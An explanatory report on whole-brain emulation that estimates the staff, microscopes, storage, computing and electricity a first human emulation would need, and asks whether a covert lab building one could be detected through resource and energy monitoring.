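# Could Whole-Brain Emulations Be Developed in Secret? Resource Needs, Energy Monitoring and the Detection of Covert Labs

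## What is a whole-brain emulation, and why might someone build one in secret?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces the brain's behaviour by reproducing its wiring and the working of its neurons. Nobody has built one of a human brain, and existing models of smaller brains are all partial. But neuroscientists are working on the necessary techniques, and philosophers have begun to ask whether a human emulation could suffer, who would control it, and what a company or an army might do with a mind that can be copied as easily as a file. Some would-be builders would have reasons to work in secret. Whether they could do so, and whether a government could find them or keep the science from them, depends a good deal on what the work physically requires.

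### How an emulation would work

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) define a simulation of a brain as a program that gives the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation as one that does so by going through the same internal steps. Formally, a brain in state x(t) that receives an input I moves to the state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and gives the output g(x(t)). A program with its own rule F simulates the brain if its outputs stay close to the brain's for the same inputs, but emulates it only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no program would track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation behave as the original might have done under the same noise.

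The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out. An emulation would instead retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

Emulation starts with a dead brain, which technicians fix chemically, cut into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph with an electron microscope, finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel to between 16 and 24 times its original width, so that light microscopes can also show single synapses. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins and see which receptors sit at a synapse, which electron microscopes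 mostly cannot show. Both methods destroy the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) warns that a team that later discovers it missed an important molecule cannot go back for it. This memo on the forum LessWrong relied heavily on an AI model for its writing and rough calculations, so its numbers are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Researchers use the images to reconstruct the connectome, the map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them. Software traces each neuron from one image to the next, and people then correct the places where it has split one neuron or merged two. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that this checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, though better tracing software is now greatly reducing the work.

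To run a connectome, researchers also need a functional model, which gives the rules for how neurons respond to signals and how their connections change over time. Neurons respond within milliseconds, and equations describing those responses have existed for decades. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days and weeks, through molecular machinery that nobody can yet follow synapse by synapse in an intact brain. The LessWrong memo treats the rules for these slower changes as the critical uncertainty. It also suggests that people differ mostly in their wiring and little in the rules, so the field might have to work out the rules only once. If so, a lab that started after someone else had published them would still need to do the scanning and computing.

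Finally, computers run the model, which is connected to a simulated or robotic body that supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements. By the memo's estimate, one human emulation running at normal speed would use tens of thousands of high-end AI chips.

Emulations could vary a great deal in how they behave. Most demonstrations so far keep the connections between neurons fixed and leave out learning. A human emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. One with slightly wrong learning rules might run for much longer and remain recognisable as the same person, but with moods and habits that gradually changed, as they can in someone on long-term medication.

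Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "person emulation" for a model that emulates one particular mind. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic instead, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to fill the gaps in the data from any one. A generic emulation strains the definition because it doesn't reproduce a particular brain, but it is still the most likely first product and raises most of the same moral and political questions.

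### Where the field stands in 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. Forty years later, no one has faithfully emulated it. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons, for a few minutes, with the worm held still. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement, but its connections are fixed and it doesn't reproduce any individual worm. Schons argues that researchers lack the data to set the neurons' parameters correctly. Computing power is not the obstacle, since a single 1980s chip could have run some 2,000 simple model neurons.

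The fruit fly has roughly 140,000 neurons, and researchers have finished and checked wiring maps, called connectomes, of a female's brain and a male's entire central nervous system. In 2024 a group at Berkeley fed artificial sugar signals into a model built on such a map, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced grooming. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model did not reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

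The mouse brain has 70 million neurons, and researchers have mapped, recorded and modelled only parts of it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is around 0.2% of the brain, and people have checked only a small part of the reconstruction. In living mice, researchers can record about a million cortical neurons at once, but too slowly to catch every signal. Models cover single regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons.

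The corresponding piece of the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers had fully checked 104 of the some 16,000 neurons identified in it. In 2024, a team at Fudan University ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, for about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, this was a simulation rather than an emulation, because the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot resolve single cells, and cut the number of synapses per neuron to a fifth or a tenth of the real figure.

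Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, but allows that the human one might take another 20 to 50 years. The LessWrong memo broadly agrees, and adds that very advanced AI could shorten the wait but would probably still need about a year, because chemistry limits how fast anyone can fix, stain and image tissue.

### Why someone might hide the work

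The motives for secrecy are conjecture, since no human emulation exists. The field shows little sign of concealment today. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and the data behind their report are public.

A ban could give people a reason to build emulations in secret. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a ban on all research into artificial consciousness. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, objects that outlawing emulations would give up whatever good they might do and could leave them to unscrupulous people on a black market. Softer rules, such as licences or ethics boards like those that review animal experiments, would tempt fewer people to hide their work but might still tempt some. A secret lab could scan brain tissue openly, since that is ordinary neuroscience, and conceal only what it ran afterwards.

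Money is a more familiar motive. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, observe that an emulation would cost vastly more to develop than to run, so whoever had the first good one could copy it and sell the copies' labour at scale. A company in that race would want to hide its progress from rivals, but only until it had something to sell, because customers would talk about the product. A military programme could use its emulations for planning or research indefinitely without selling anything, and would mainly need to deceive other states. A covert lab is any group that works on emulation while hiding the work from the authorities or from other states, and it may well have a government behind it.

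The worst motive for secrecy is to exploit the emulation, which would have no one to defend its interests. Its owner could make it work without pay or rest, wipe its memory, and delete it when it stopped being useful. The law on emulated minds is unsettled, and secrecy would let a lab avoid a court ruling on how it treats its emulation.

### Why anyone would want oversight

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, his rule is that researchers should assume an emulation might have whatever mental properties the original had, and treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Emulations would also be unusually easy to harm, because anyone with access to the computer could alter, erase or secretly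 copy them.

Bradley and Saad work through what this could mean for a human-like mind. Their invented company assembles an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers and tunes her until she thinks coherently and does what the company wants. Its engineers erase her memories, frighten her out of unwelcome thoughts, and test her by letting her believe she has escaped. For office work, they reset her to the moment after a refreshing nap. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in the story, including deception, confinement, exploitation and the destruction of many earlier Emmas. They offer it as an illustration, not a forecast. However, the story is weaker as an argument for hunting covert labs because the company operates openly and follows the safety rules of its day. Finding hidden labs would protect emulations only where the law already forbade such treatment in labs that operate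 openly.

Emulation also raises a strategic worry that doesn't depend on anyone's welfare. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tie this worry to computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, but more likely to upset the balance between states if processing time is easy to steal, presumably because whoever seized other people's computers could run copied workers on them.

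Not everyone accepts that an emulation would feel anything. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, grants that what makes something a belief may largely be what causes it and which inferences and actions it leads to, so a copy of the brain's organisation might have beliefs. He is much less sure that it would have experiences, such as seeing green. Some theories of consciousness require only the right organisation, but on a biological theory the material matters too, perhaps because consciousness arises from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. A program that reproduced only the wiring would miss this.

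Part of this criticism applies to a simpler kind of emulation than researchers now have in mind. Schons's list of what an emulation must contain includes changing connections, hormones and some cells other than neurons, as well as the wiring diagram. More detail in the program would not satisfy someone who thinks the biological material itself is essential, and no foreseeable experiment would settle the matter. If Mandelbaum's doubts are right, there is little reason to protect emulations from suffering. There would still be commercial and military reasons for wanting to know who has one, because those depend on what an emulation can do.

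### Hidden labs and withheld science

Secrecy can mean two different things here. A covert lab hides its own work, which is the problem oversight has to solve. Scientists or governments may also try to prevent that problem by not publishing a scanning method or a functional model, so that other people cannot build an emulation at all. A single government could do both by classifying the research and secretly running its own emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg lean tentatively towards open research, provided the computers can be made secure.

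A protection agency is a hypothetical public body that would protect emulated minds from abuse and find unlawful labs. No existing agency has this task.

The name adapts an idea of Chomanski's, but his "sim protection agencies" are private firms that compete for customers. Emulations would earn money, spend some of it on protection, and switch firms if the service was bad. He prefers this to a single official protector because officials, too, can be ignorant or self-interested, and he cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. But an emulation inside a covert lab cannot choose or change firms. Chomanski notes that a person whose own mind was to be copied could sign up with a firm beforehand, though nobody could have done so for a generic emulation pooled from many donors. A private firm would also normally lack the power to search a building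 or demand an electricity company's records. A public body therefore seems better suited to finding hidden labs, even if Chomanski is right about how such bodies tend to behave.

He discusses hidden labs in a footnote, which appears to contain the earliest published suggestion to look for them through their power use. He says secrecy would be a problem for any system of protection. But building emulations would presumably take substantial resources and staff, and the more people a project involves, the harder it is to keep secret. Protection agencies would also have an incentive to find inventive ways of discovering clandestine labs, and he suggests one in parentheses: "energy use monitoring, perhaps?" He doesn't estimate the staff, resources or energy needed.

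## How many people and machines would the first human emulation need?

The LessWrong memo gives the fullest public estimate, but its staff and equipment figures come mostly from its rough, largely AI-written appendices. Many of the inputs come from Zanichelli and colleagues, so agreement between the two is only weak confirmation. The appendices also contain some arithmetic errors, two of which affect how large a lab would look.

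The basic unit is the scope-year, the work of one microscope running day and night for a year. A lab can complete the same number of scope-years by running many microscopes for a short time or a few for a long time.

### Scanning with electron microscopes

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers want images whose voxels (three-dimensional pixels) are 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, an image of the whole brain would contain about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. The scanning time is that number divided by the combined speed of the microscopes.

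The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues put the sustained rate at only 100 to 200 million, after allowing for downtime and changes of sample. At 200 million, twenty microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. This is a projection, although the memo describes it as a completed scan. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this finely. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so it would need about 190,000 microscope-years.

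That figure is optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate that a ten-year human scan would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, or 300,000 scope-years. They separately estimate that a five-year mouse scan would take 40 to 50 microscopes. Multiplying that by 2,400 gives 480,000 to 600,000 scope-years for a human, so the published figures for this kind of machine differ about threefold.

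One such microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. The memo's total for a human brain is on the order of $100 billion. Only a handful of facilities own several of the fast models, and a lab willing to wait ten years would still need at least 19,000 microscopes. It is hard to imagine even a government hiding that many. X-ray microscopes may one day be quicker, but they need a beamline at a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and existing beamlines have more applicants than they can serve.

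### Scanning with expansion microscopes

Expansion microscopy swells tissue with a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. Once the gel has set, a technician loosens the tissue so it can stretch, adds water, and repeats the process with a second gel. At 16 times the original width, a 20-nanometre detail becomes 320 nanometres wide, which an ordinary light microscope can just resolve. The whole procedure, including staining with fluorescent antibodies, takes four to five days.

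In the best demonstration so far, Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) used a method called LICONN to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, on a standard microscope that costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Running continuously at that pace, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain would therefore take roughly 900,000 microscope-years, several times more than with electron microscopy.

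The microscope is the slow part, recording only 17 million voxels a second. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million, about 56 times as many, and costs $175,000 to $250,000. Using it would cut the 900,000 microscope-years to 16,000, the memo's most favourable figure.

Nobody has yet combined ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution. ExA-SPIM has reached its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth, which is far too coarse for tracing every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a custom lens and greater swelling of the tissue to bring the sideways figure down to between 50 and 150 nanometres, still coarser than LICONN's 20. The estimate of 16,000 scope-years covers only a single pass. Each pass can show four to six proteins, and a lab that wanted a full set of receptors might need three or four passes, which would raise the total to between 48,000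 and 64,000 scope-years. Software that learns to predict a protein's location from the shape of the tissue could make some of those passes unnecessary.

The estimate of 16,000 scope-years assumes equipment that engineers can outline but that nobody can buy yet. It is still the right figure for testing whether a covert lab could stay small, because it is the lowest of the estimates. If a lab would be conspicuous at 16,000 scope-years, it would be more conspicuous at any of the higher figures.

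### The staff and space for a one-year scan

To finish in a year, the lab would need 16,000 microscopes. In the memo's plan, technicians cut the brain into 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre across, and treat each one with the gels and stains. Most of the processing time is waiting, but each cube needs about 1.5 hours of hands-on work with one round of staining, or 2.5 hours with three or four. The whole brain would take 1.8 to 3 million hours, or 900 to 1,500 people working for a year. The memo gives a wider range of 1,000 to 2,000 people. Building the microscopes would take another 500 to 2,000, so the project would need 1,500 to 4,000 full-time workers at its peak, about as many as one large factory.

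The number of technicians depends heavily on the size of the pieces. Current protocols use slices 50 to 70 thousandths of a millimetre thick, because the chemicals have to soak all the way through. If the lab had to cut the memo's cubes into slices that thin, it would have 14 to 20 times as many pieces to handle. Wider slices would mean fewer pieces. Nobody has tried the method on anything near the scale of a human brain.

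The memo's figure for laboratory space, by contrast, is too high. A one-millimetre cube that swells to sixteen times its original width is 16 millimetres wide and has a volume of about four millilitres, so the 6,500 or so cubes in process at any time would fill about 27 litres. The memo instead gives each swollen cube a width of 16 centimetres and a volume of four litres, which makes 25 to 30 cubic metres of gel.

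The microscopes would take up far more room. The appendix gives 6.5 hours as the imaging time for each cube, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Even with the faster optics, 16,000 microscope-years spread over 1.2 million cubes is nearly five days per cube. No published figure exists for the floor space each microscope would need, but at an assumed four square metres, including access, 16,000 of them would cover 64,000 square metres. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise compare a human scanning facility to a modern semiconductor plant.

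### Storage and computers

At 10-nanometre resolution, the raw images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The world's total storage capacity in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. Existing software can compress such images by a factor of up to 128 without spoiling later tracing, which would reduce them to 16 to 22 exabytes. The memo's estimate is 10 exabytes, based on a slightly lower raw total. Renting 10 exabytes of cloud storage would cost about $2.4 billion a year, while buying the hardware would cost $100 million to $500 million.

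A covert lab could manage with far less storage if it traced the neurons as the images came in and then deleted the images. The finished wiring map takes up only a few petabytes, thousands of times less than the images. Deleting them would be risky, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs and the tissue would no longer exist to be scanned again. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect early projects to keep enough raw data to show the structures inside cells.

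By the memo's central estimate, running the finished emulation would take about 20,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. One H100-equivalent is computing hardware equal to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Memory determines the number of chips, because together they must hold the state of some 170 trillion synapses and each holds only 80 gigabytes. The microscopes and computers would also use electricity, which is the trace Chomanski had in mind.

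### What automation would change

The memo's estimate of 1,500 to 4,000 workers doesn't include anyone to check the tracing of neurons. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research, is the largest recent improvement. It generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons, then uses a second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people have checked, to assess whether each result has a plausible shape. Its developers report that it lets people check 84 times as much tissue in the same time. They tested it on high-quality images, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that it has yet to be proven on other data. An 84-fold gain would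 still leave some 1.8 million person-years of checking for a human brain. Reducing that to 1,000 person-years would require checkers to spend less than a tenth of a second on each neuron.

Tracing therefore has to become almost fully automatic before anyone can map a human brain. Schons reports that many experts expect this soon. Automation would especially help a covert lab, which would otherwise need a large staff to check the tracing. A rival approach, from the research organisation E11 Bio, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins so that software can match up stray fragments. But neurons have to make those proteins while they are alive, from genes that a virus carries in. A lab would therefore have to treat a human donor before death, and the best virus that can travel through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

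Robots could take over much of the tissue work, since it is repetitive (about 3,300 cubes a day in a one-year scan) and liquid-handling machines already do similar jobs. The memo's crude guess is that custom robots would cost about as much as the people they replaced, on the order of billions of dollars. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary from the same project as Zanichelli's report, lists a robotic "BrainFab" among the things more than $1 billion could fund. Neither source gives a measured saving in staff. As an illustration, if robots did nine-tenths of the handling, a one-year scan would need 100 to 200 technicians, plus people to maintain the robots. A smaller staff would mean fewer people who could reveal the project, though the lab would have more unusual machinery to explain.

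### The functional model and the practice animals

A scan gives the wiring but not the rules by which synapses change. To learn those rules, the memo mainly proposes a very large set of experiments. In each one, researchers would grow a neuron from stem cells, stimulate it in a known way, wait, and then fix it and read out its molecules. The readout destroys the neuron, so each experiment captures only a single moment, at a cost of $30 to $100. A million experiments would take about 60 microscopes, five automated cell-culture systems and $100 million, and the programme would look much like a drug company's screening lab. A hundred million would take 6,000 microscopes, 500 culture systems and $5–10 billion, more than the cost of the scan itself. Nobody knows which number is closer to what would be needed.

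Computer simulation could replace some of this work. The memo describes modelling a small part of a neuron molecule by molecule, which shows every moment of a process instead of only the last. But with present methods, each run would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical experiment. Better algorithms might close that gap, and a lab could then replace benches and incubators with computers, which attract less attention.

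The lab would also want to practise on animals, because a mistake on the human brain is irreversible. Schons expects the work to start with insects or young fish, whose brains have fewer than a million neurons. He thinks an accurate emulation at that size could take three to eight years and about $100 million. Much of the money would pay for recordings from living animals, which researchers need to tune the model. In one project on zebrafish larvae, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google needed hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons from a fish and then scan the same fish's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

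A mouse would come next, and plausibly several. Schons estimates that a first mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and a first mouse connectome between $100 million and a few hundred million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that manual proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion for a mouse connectome, so his much lower estimate depends almost entirely on automatic tracing. Imaging would take far fewer resources. If a human brain takes 16,000 microscope-years, a mouse brain takes about seven, so seven microscopes could image one in a year, and an ordinary university institute could house them. The animal work would all fit in with open neuroscience, and a lab could publish most of it.

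### Why the cost estimates run from $1 billion to $100 billion

The published totals differ mainly because they cover different things. The lowest, $1–2 billion, covers microscope parts but not chemicals and antibodies, which the memo doesn't price. Every $100 spent on these per cube would add $120 million. Elsewhere the memo gives $4 billion for the same scan, which matches the cost of 16,000 complete microscopes at $250,000 each. It also gives about $1 billion for a scan spread over the three to five years that the equipment lasts.

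Adding the memo's separate items gives a wider range, roughly $1 billion to $16 billion. Microscopes come to $1–4 billion, a year's storage to $0.1–2.4 billion, and the functional model to $0.1–10 billion. The total excludes buildings, wages, reagents, animal work, failed attempts and the computers needed to run the emulation.

Schons estimates that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, if emulation succeeds in small animals first. That estimate covers the whole effort, and he says the cost could easily be ten times higher. He also multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome at today's prices by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for a first human connectome alone. Presumably he expects prices to fall before anyone attempts one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts the cost of a human emulation at more than $10 billion and suggests that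 governments, philanthropists and industry could share it, as they might for another CERN or Human Genome Project.

A covert lab would not have to pay for all of this, because it could copy any published methods, software and learning rules and begin with the scan. The tens of billions are closer to what the first lab would spend if nobody shared their work. The memo's lower figures are a better guide for a lab that starts later, but only once the faster optics exist.

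### A smaller lab over a longer time

Because the scan is a fixed amount of work, a lab can be smaller if it takes longer. The table divides 16,000 scope-years, and the memo's estimate of tissue work, by the length of the scan.

| Length of scan | Microscopes | Tissue workers | Total tissue work (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64,000 | 4,000–8,000 | 1,000–2,000 |
| 1 year | 16,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 1,000–2,000 |
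| 5 years | 3,200 | 200–400 | 1,000–2,000 |
| 10 years | 1,600 | 100–200 | 1,000–2,000 |
| 20 years | 800 | 50–100 | 1,000–2,000 |

Spread over ten years, the project would no longer resemble a factory. Its microscopes, at the same four square metres each, would fit in a 6,400-square-metre warehouse, and its one or two hundred technicians could pass for the staff of a medium-sized biotechnology company. The last column doesn't shrink, however, because the lab still has to pay for the same number of person-years. It also has to keep its secret for ten years instead of one, and if people come and go, the number who have ever worked there may not fall by much.

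Allowing more time would not solve the microscope supply problem either. The memo puts world production of suitable research microscopes at a few hundred a year, without giving a source. If the true number is 400, 16,000 microscopes would take forty years of world output and 1,600 would take four. Microscopes also wear out. If they last three to five years, a lab with 1,600 must replace 320 to 530 a year, about as many as the whole world makes. A covert lab would almost certainly have to build its own. The instruments are fairly simple, with a laser, lenses, a camera and a moving stage, and the memo's figures imply that the parts for each cost $50,000 to $100,000.

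A lab could also use time by waiting for better microscopes. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the capacity to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. A lab with 800 of today's best microscopes would need twenty years to finish scanning. If microscopes improve at the same pace, a lab that waited ten years and then bought 800 new ones would finish in another four, six years sooner than if it had started today. So the scanning footprint of a covert lab in the 2040s could be several times smaller than any figure in the table, and a patient group has little reason to begin early.

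### Which inputs would stand out

Most of what the lab needs is ordinary. Thousands of companies buy AI chips, storage, incubators and pipetting robots, and laboratory technicians are easy to hire. Even the microscopes are individually unremarkable. But an agency could try to track unusual purchases, such as an order for a thousand matching cameras or objective lenses, or a standing order for enough antibodies against synaptic proteins to treat a million samples. The lab would also need at least one human brain preserved at death, or very soon after, well enough to keep its synapses intact.

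Specialists would be the hardest input to replace. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the total at no more than about 5,000 even when neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. A lab of 1,500 therefore couldn't consist mostly of experts. It would need a core who understood the gels, optics, tracing software and neuron models and could train everyone else. Schons stresses that much of this knowledge is tacit and takes years of practice to acquire, so a lab could not get all of it from papers. A core of 25 would be at least a twentieth of the people working directly on emulation, and their colleagues would notice if they all stopped publishing.

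## How much electricity would an emulation use, now and later?

The main published estimates of what a human emulation would need are in operations per second, bytes of memory and numbers of chips. Converting these to electricity use is simple once one knows how much power each chip draws. The central case in the memo that supplied the microscope and staffing figures would need about 28 megawatts (MW), roughly the average demand of 23,000 American homes. Other defensible assumptions give anything from about twenty kilowatts to more than a gigawatt.

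### From neurons to arithmetic

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power needed to emulate the human brain at two levels of detail. In the simpler version, each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. The program tracks only the voltage across the neuron's membrane, which rises with incoming signals, leaks away between them, and resets after the neuron fires. This takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The more detailed version uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane, and divides each neuron into five compartments so that a distant branch can behave differently from the cell body. Its synapses weaken with heavy use and then recover. Neither version includes long-term learning.

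The detailed version moves forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so one second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. The memo takes the cost of each part from the same researchers' data files, in FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second), and multiplies:

- Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million FLOP/s ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total rounds to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it.

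### From arithmetic to chips

An H100's general-purpose cores can do 67 trillion operations a second. Dividing the number of operations an emulation needs each second by this figure gives about 200,000 chips. (The H100 also has much faster "tensor cores", but these multiply dense tables of numbers, and the brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for that.) This estimate leaves out some factors that would raise the number of chips and others that would lower it.

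This estimate is too low because the chips must also fetch the data they work on. If the program reads 16 bytes for every synapse 10,000 times a second, it moves 27 exabytes a second, while the memory of one H100 delivers only about 3 terabytes a second. The emulation would need nine million chips if they could not reuse any of the data they fetched. Allowing for some reuse, the memo estimates that it would need 400,000 to 1 million.

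That figure is too high because nearly all of the computation it includes is unnecessary. Cortical neurons fire about one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9% of the steps no signal reaches a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, working out its recovery since the last signal in a single calculation. This takes about 100 operations per signal, instead of 80,000 every second. At one signal a second, that reduces the work on synapses 800-fold. The reduction for the whole simulation is much smaller, because the neurons still need an update at every step and the chips take time to pass signals to each other. The memo estimates an overall gain of 10 to 50 times. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings, but warn that few programs for graphics processors support this method and that the savings shrink in dense, busy networks.

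The memo then adds long-term learning, which roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the data, and halves the precision of many of the stored numbers. About 5,000 chips could handle the arithmetic, which is about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But holding the 3.5 petabytes of synapse data takes about 44,000 chips, so memory determines the size of the machine.

The memo gets from there to its central figure of 20,000 chips by assuming that a lab could delete the weakest synapses without harming the emulation. It says nobody has validated this for detailed brain models. The central case needs 2 petabytes, which strictly requires 25,000 chips. Without the deletions, the memo's upper figure of 40,000 chips is the better estimate.

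Schons also arrives at 20,000 graphics processors, but for the simplest possible neurons. He estimates that the emulation would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The memory would fit on 12,500 to 37,500 H100s. To do the arithmetic, each of his 20,000 chips would have to perform 500 trillion operations a second, which an H100 can reach only with its tensor cores. Using ordinary cores would take about 150,000 chips, unless the program were event-driven. The two estimates of 20,000 therefore agree partly by accident.

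### From chips to megawatts

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, and its standard server with eight of them at up to 10.2 kilowatts. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including the server's fans, ordinary processors and network cards. Cooling and power conversion add about a tenth in an efficient data centre, bringing the total to 1.4 kilowatts per chip. In a converted warehouse they might add a third to a half, and 20,000 chips would then draw between 34 and 38 megawatts.

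| Case | H100s | Power at 1.4 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's useful work only, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 15 | 21 kW |
| Event-driven, most synapses deleted | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| Event-driven, some synapses deleted | 20,000 | 28 MW |
| Event-driven, all synapses kept | 40,000 | 56 MW |
| Every synapse updated at every step, arithmetic only | 200,000 | 280 MW |
| The same, allowing for data movement | 400,000–1,000,000 | 560–1,400 MW |

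The middle rows can be checked against an existing supercomputer, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which draws about 30 MW according to the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. Zanichelli and colleagues put its fast memory at 5.4 petabytes, so the memo's 3.5 petabytes would fill about two-thirds of it. This comparison doesn't show whether El Capitan could run such a model at normal speed.

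These figures also assume that the chips are always busy, but many would not be. With 20,000 chips, updating the neurons takes about 11 of the 100 microseconds available for each step at normal speed. Synapses and messages take additional time, but the chips would still spend part of each step waiting, and a waiting chip draws less than its rated power. So 28 MW is closer to the maximum for a machine of that size than to the average. This idle time is also the reason for the memo's estimate that the same chips could run an emulation at up to five times normal speed.

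### Why the estimates differ so much

The first row of the table uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching the brain's performance would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which fifteen H100s could supply. Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, but an emulation has to go through the brain's own steps, most of which may be irrelevant to any particular task.

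A lab could try to get closer to Carlsmith's figure by training a small neural network to imitate a finished emulation. The memo guesses that a network could learn to predict the emulation's next few seconds of behaviour with fairly little computation, but is much less confident about behaviour over months or years, since learning that might require running the emulation for just as long. A company that wanted cheap labour might settle for the imitation, but it would first have to run the full emulation, at full power, to give the network something to imitate.

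The biological brain uses about 20 watts, so 28 MW would power 1.4 million brains. The physicist Lawrence Krauss used such a comparison in 2015 to argue that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over half of what humanity then used. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, worked backwards from this claim. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, his average for the computers of the time, 10 terawatts corresponds to 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is more than most researchers think the brain performs. He warned that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". He applied this warning to his own work, in which he had once used 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP/s to be on the safe side. People who count only conscious thought put the brain's processing at perhaps 40 bits a second.

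The warning applies fully to emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that an emulation would need between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail matters. At the H100's efficiency, the low end would draw 21 kilowatts and the high end about a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If emulation needs that much detail, nobody will build one, secretly or openly.

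Within the narrower range that people take seriously, two inputs matter most. One is the number of synapses, for which the memo uses 170 trillion and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on simulating the whole human brain, gives a thousand trillion. At the higher figure, the central case would need six times as much memory, about 120,000 chips in total, and 165 MW of power.

The other is the complexity of each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues note that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, whereas their own has five. With 500, the neurons alone would require 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Event-driven software would not help, because the neurons need updating whether or not signals arrive. Even at half precision, that would take 230,000 chips and about 320 MW. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (2024), Wang and Aimone, who work on brain-like computing at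 Sandia National Laboratories, suggest that learning and realistic branches could eventually make neurons the largest part of the computing load. If so, arithmetic would again determine the size of the machine, and the memo's figures would be too low.

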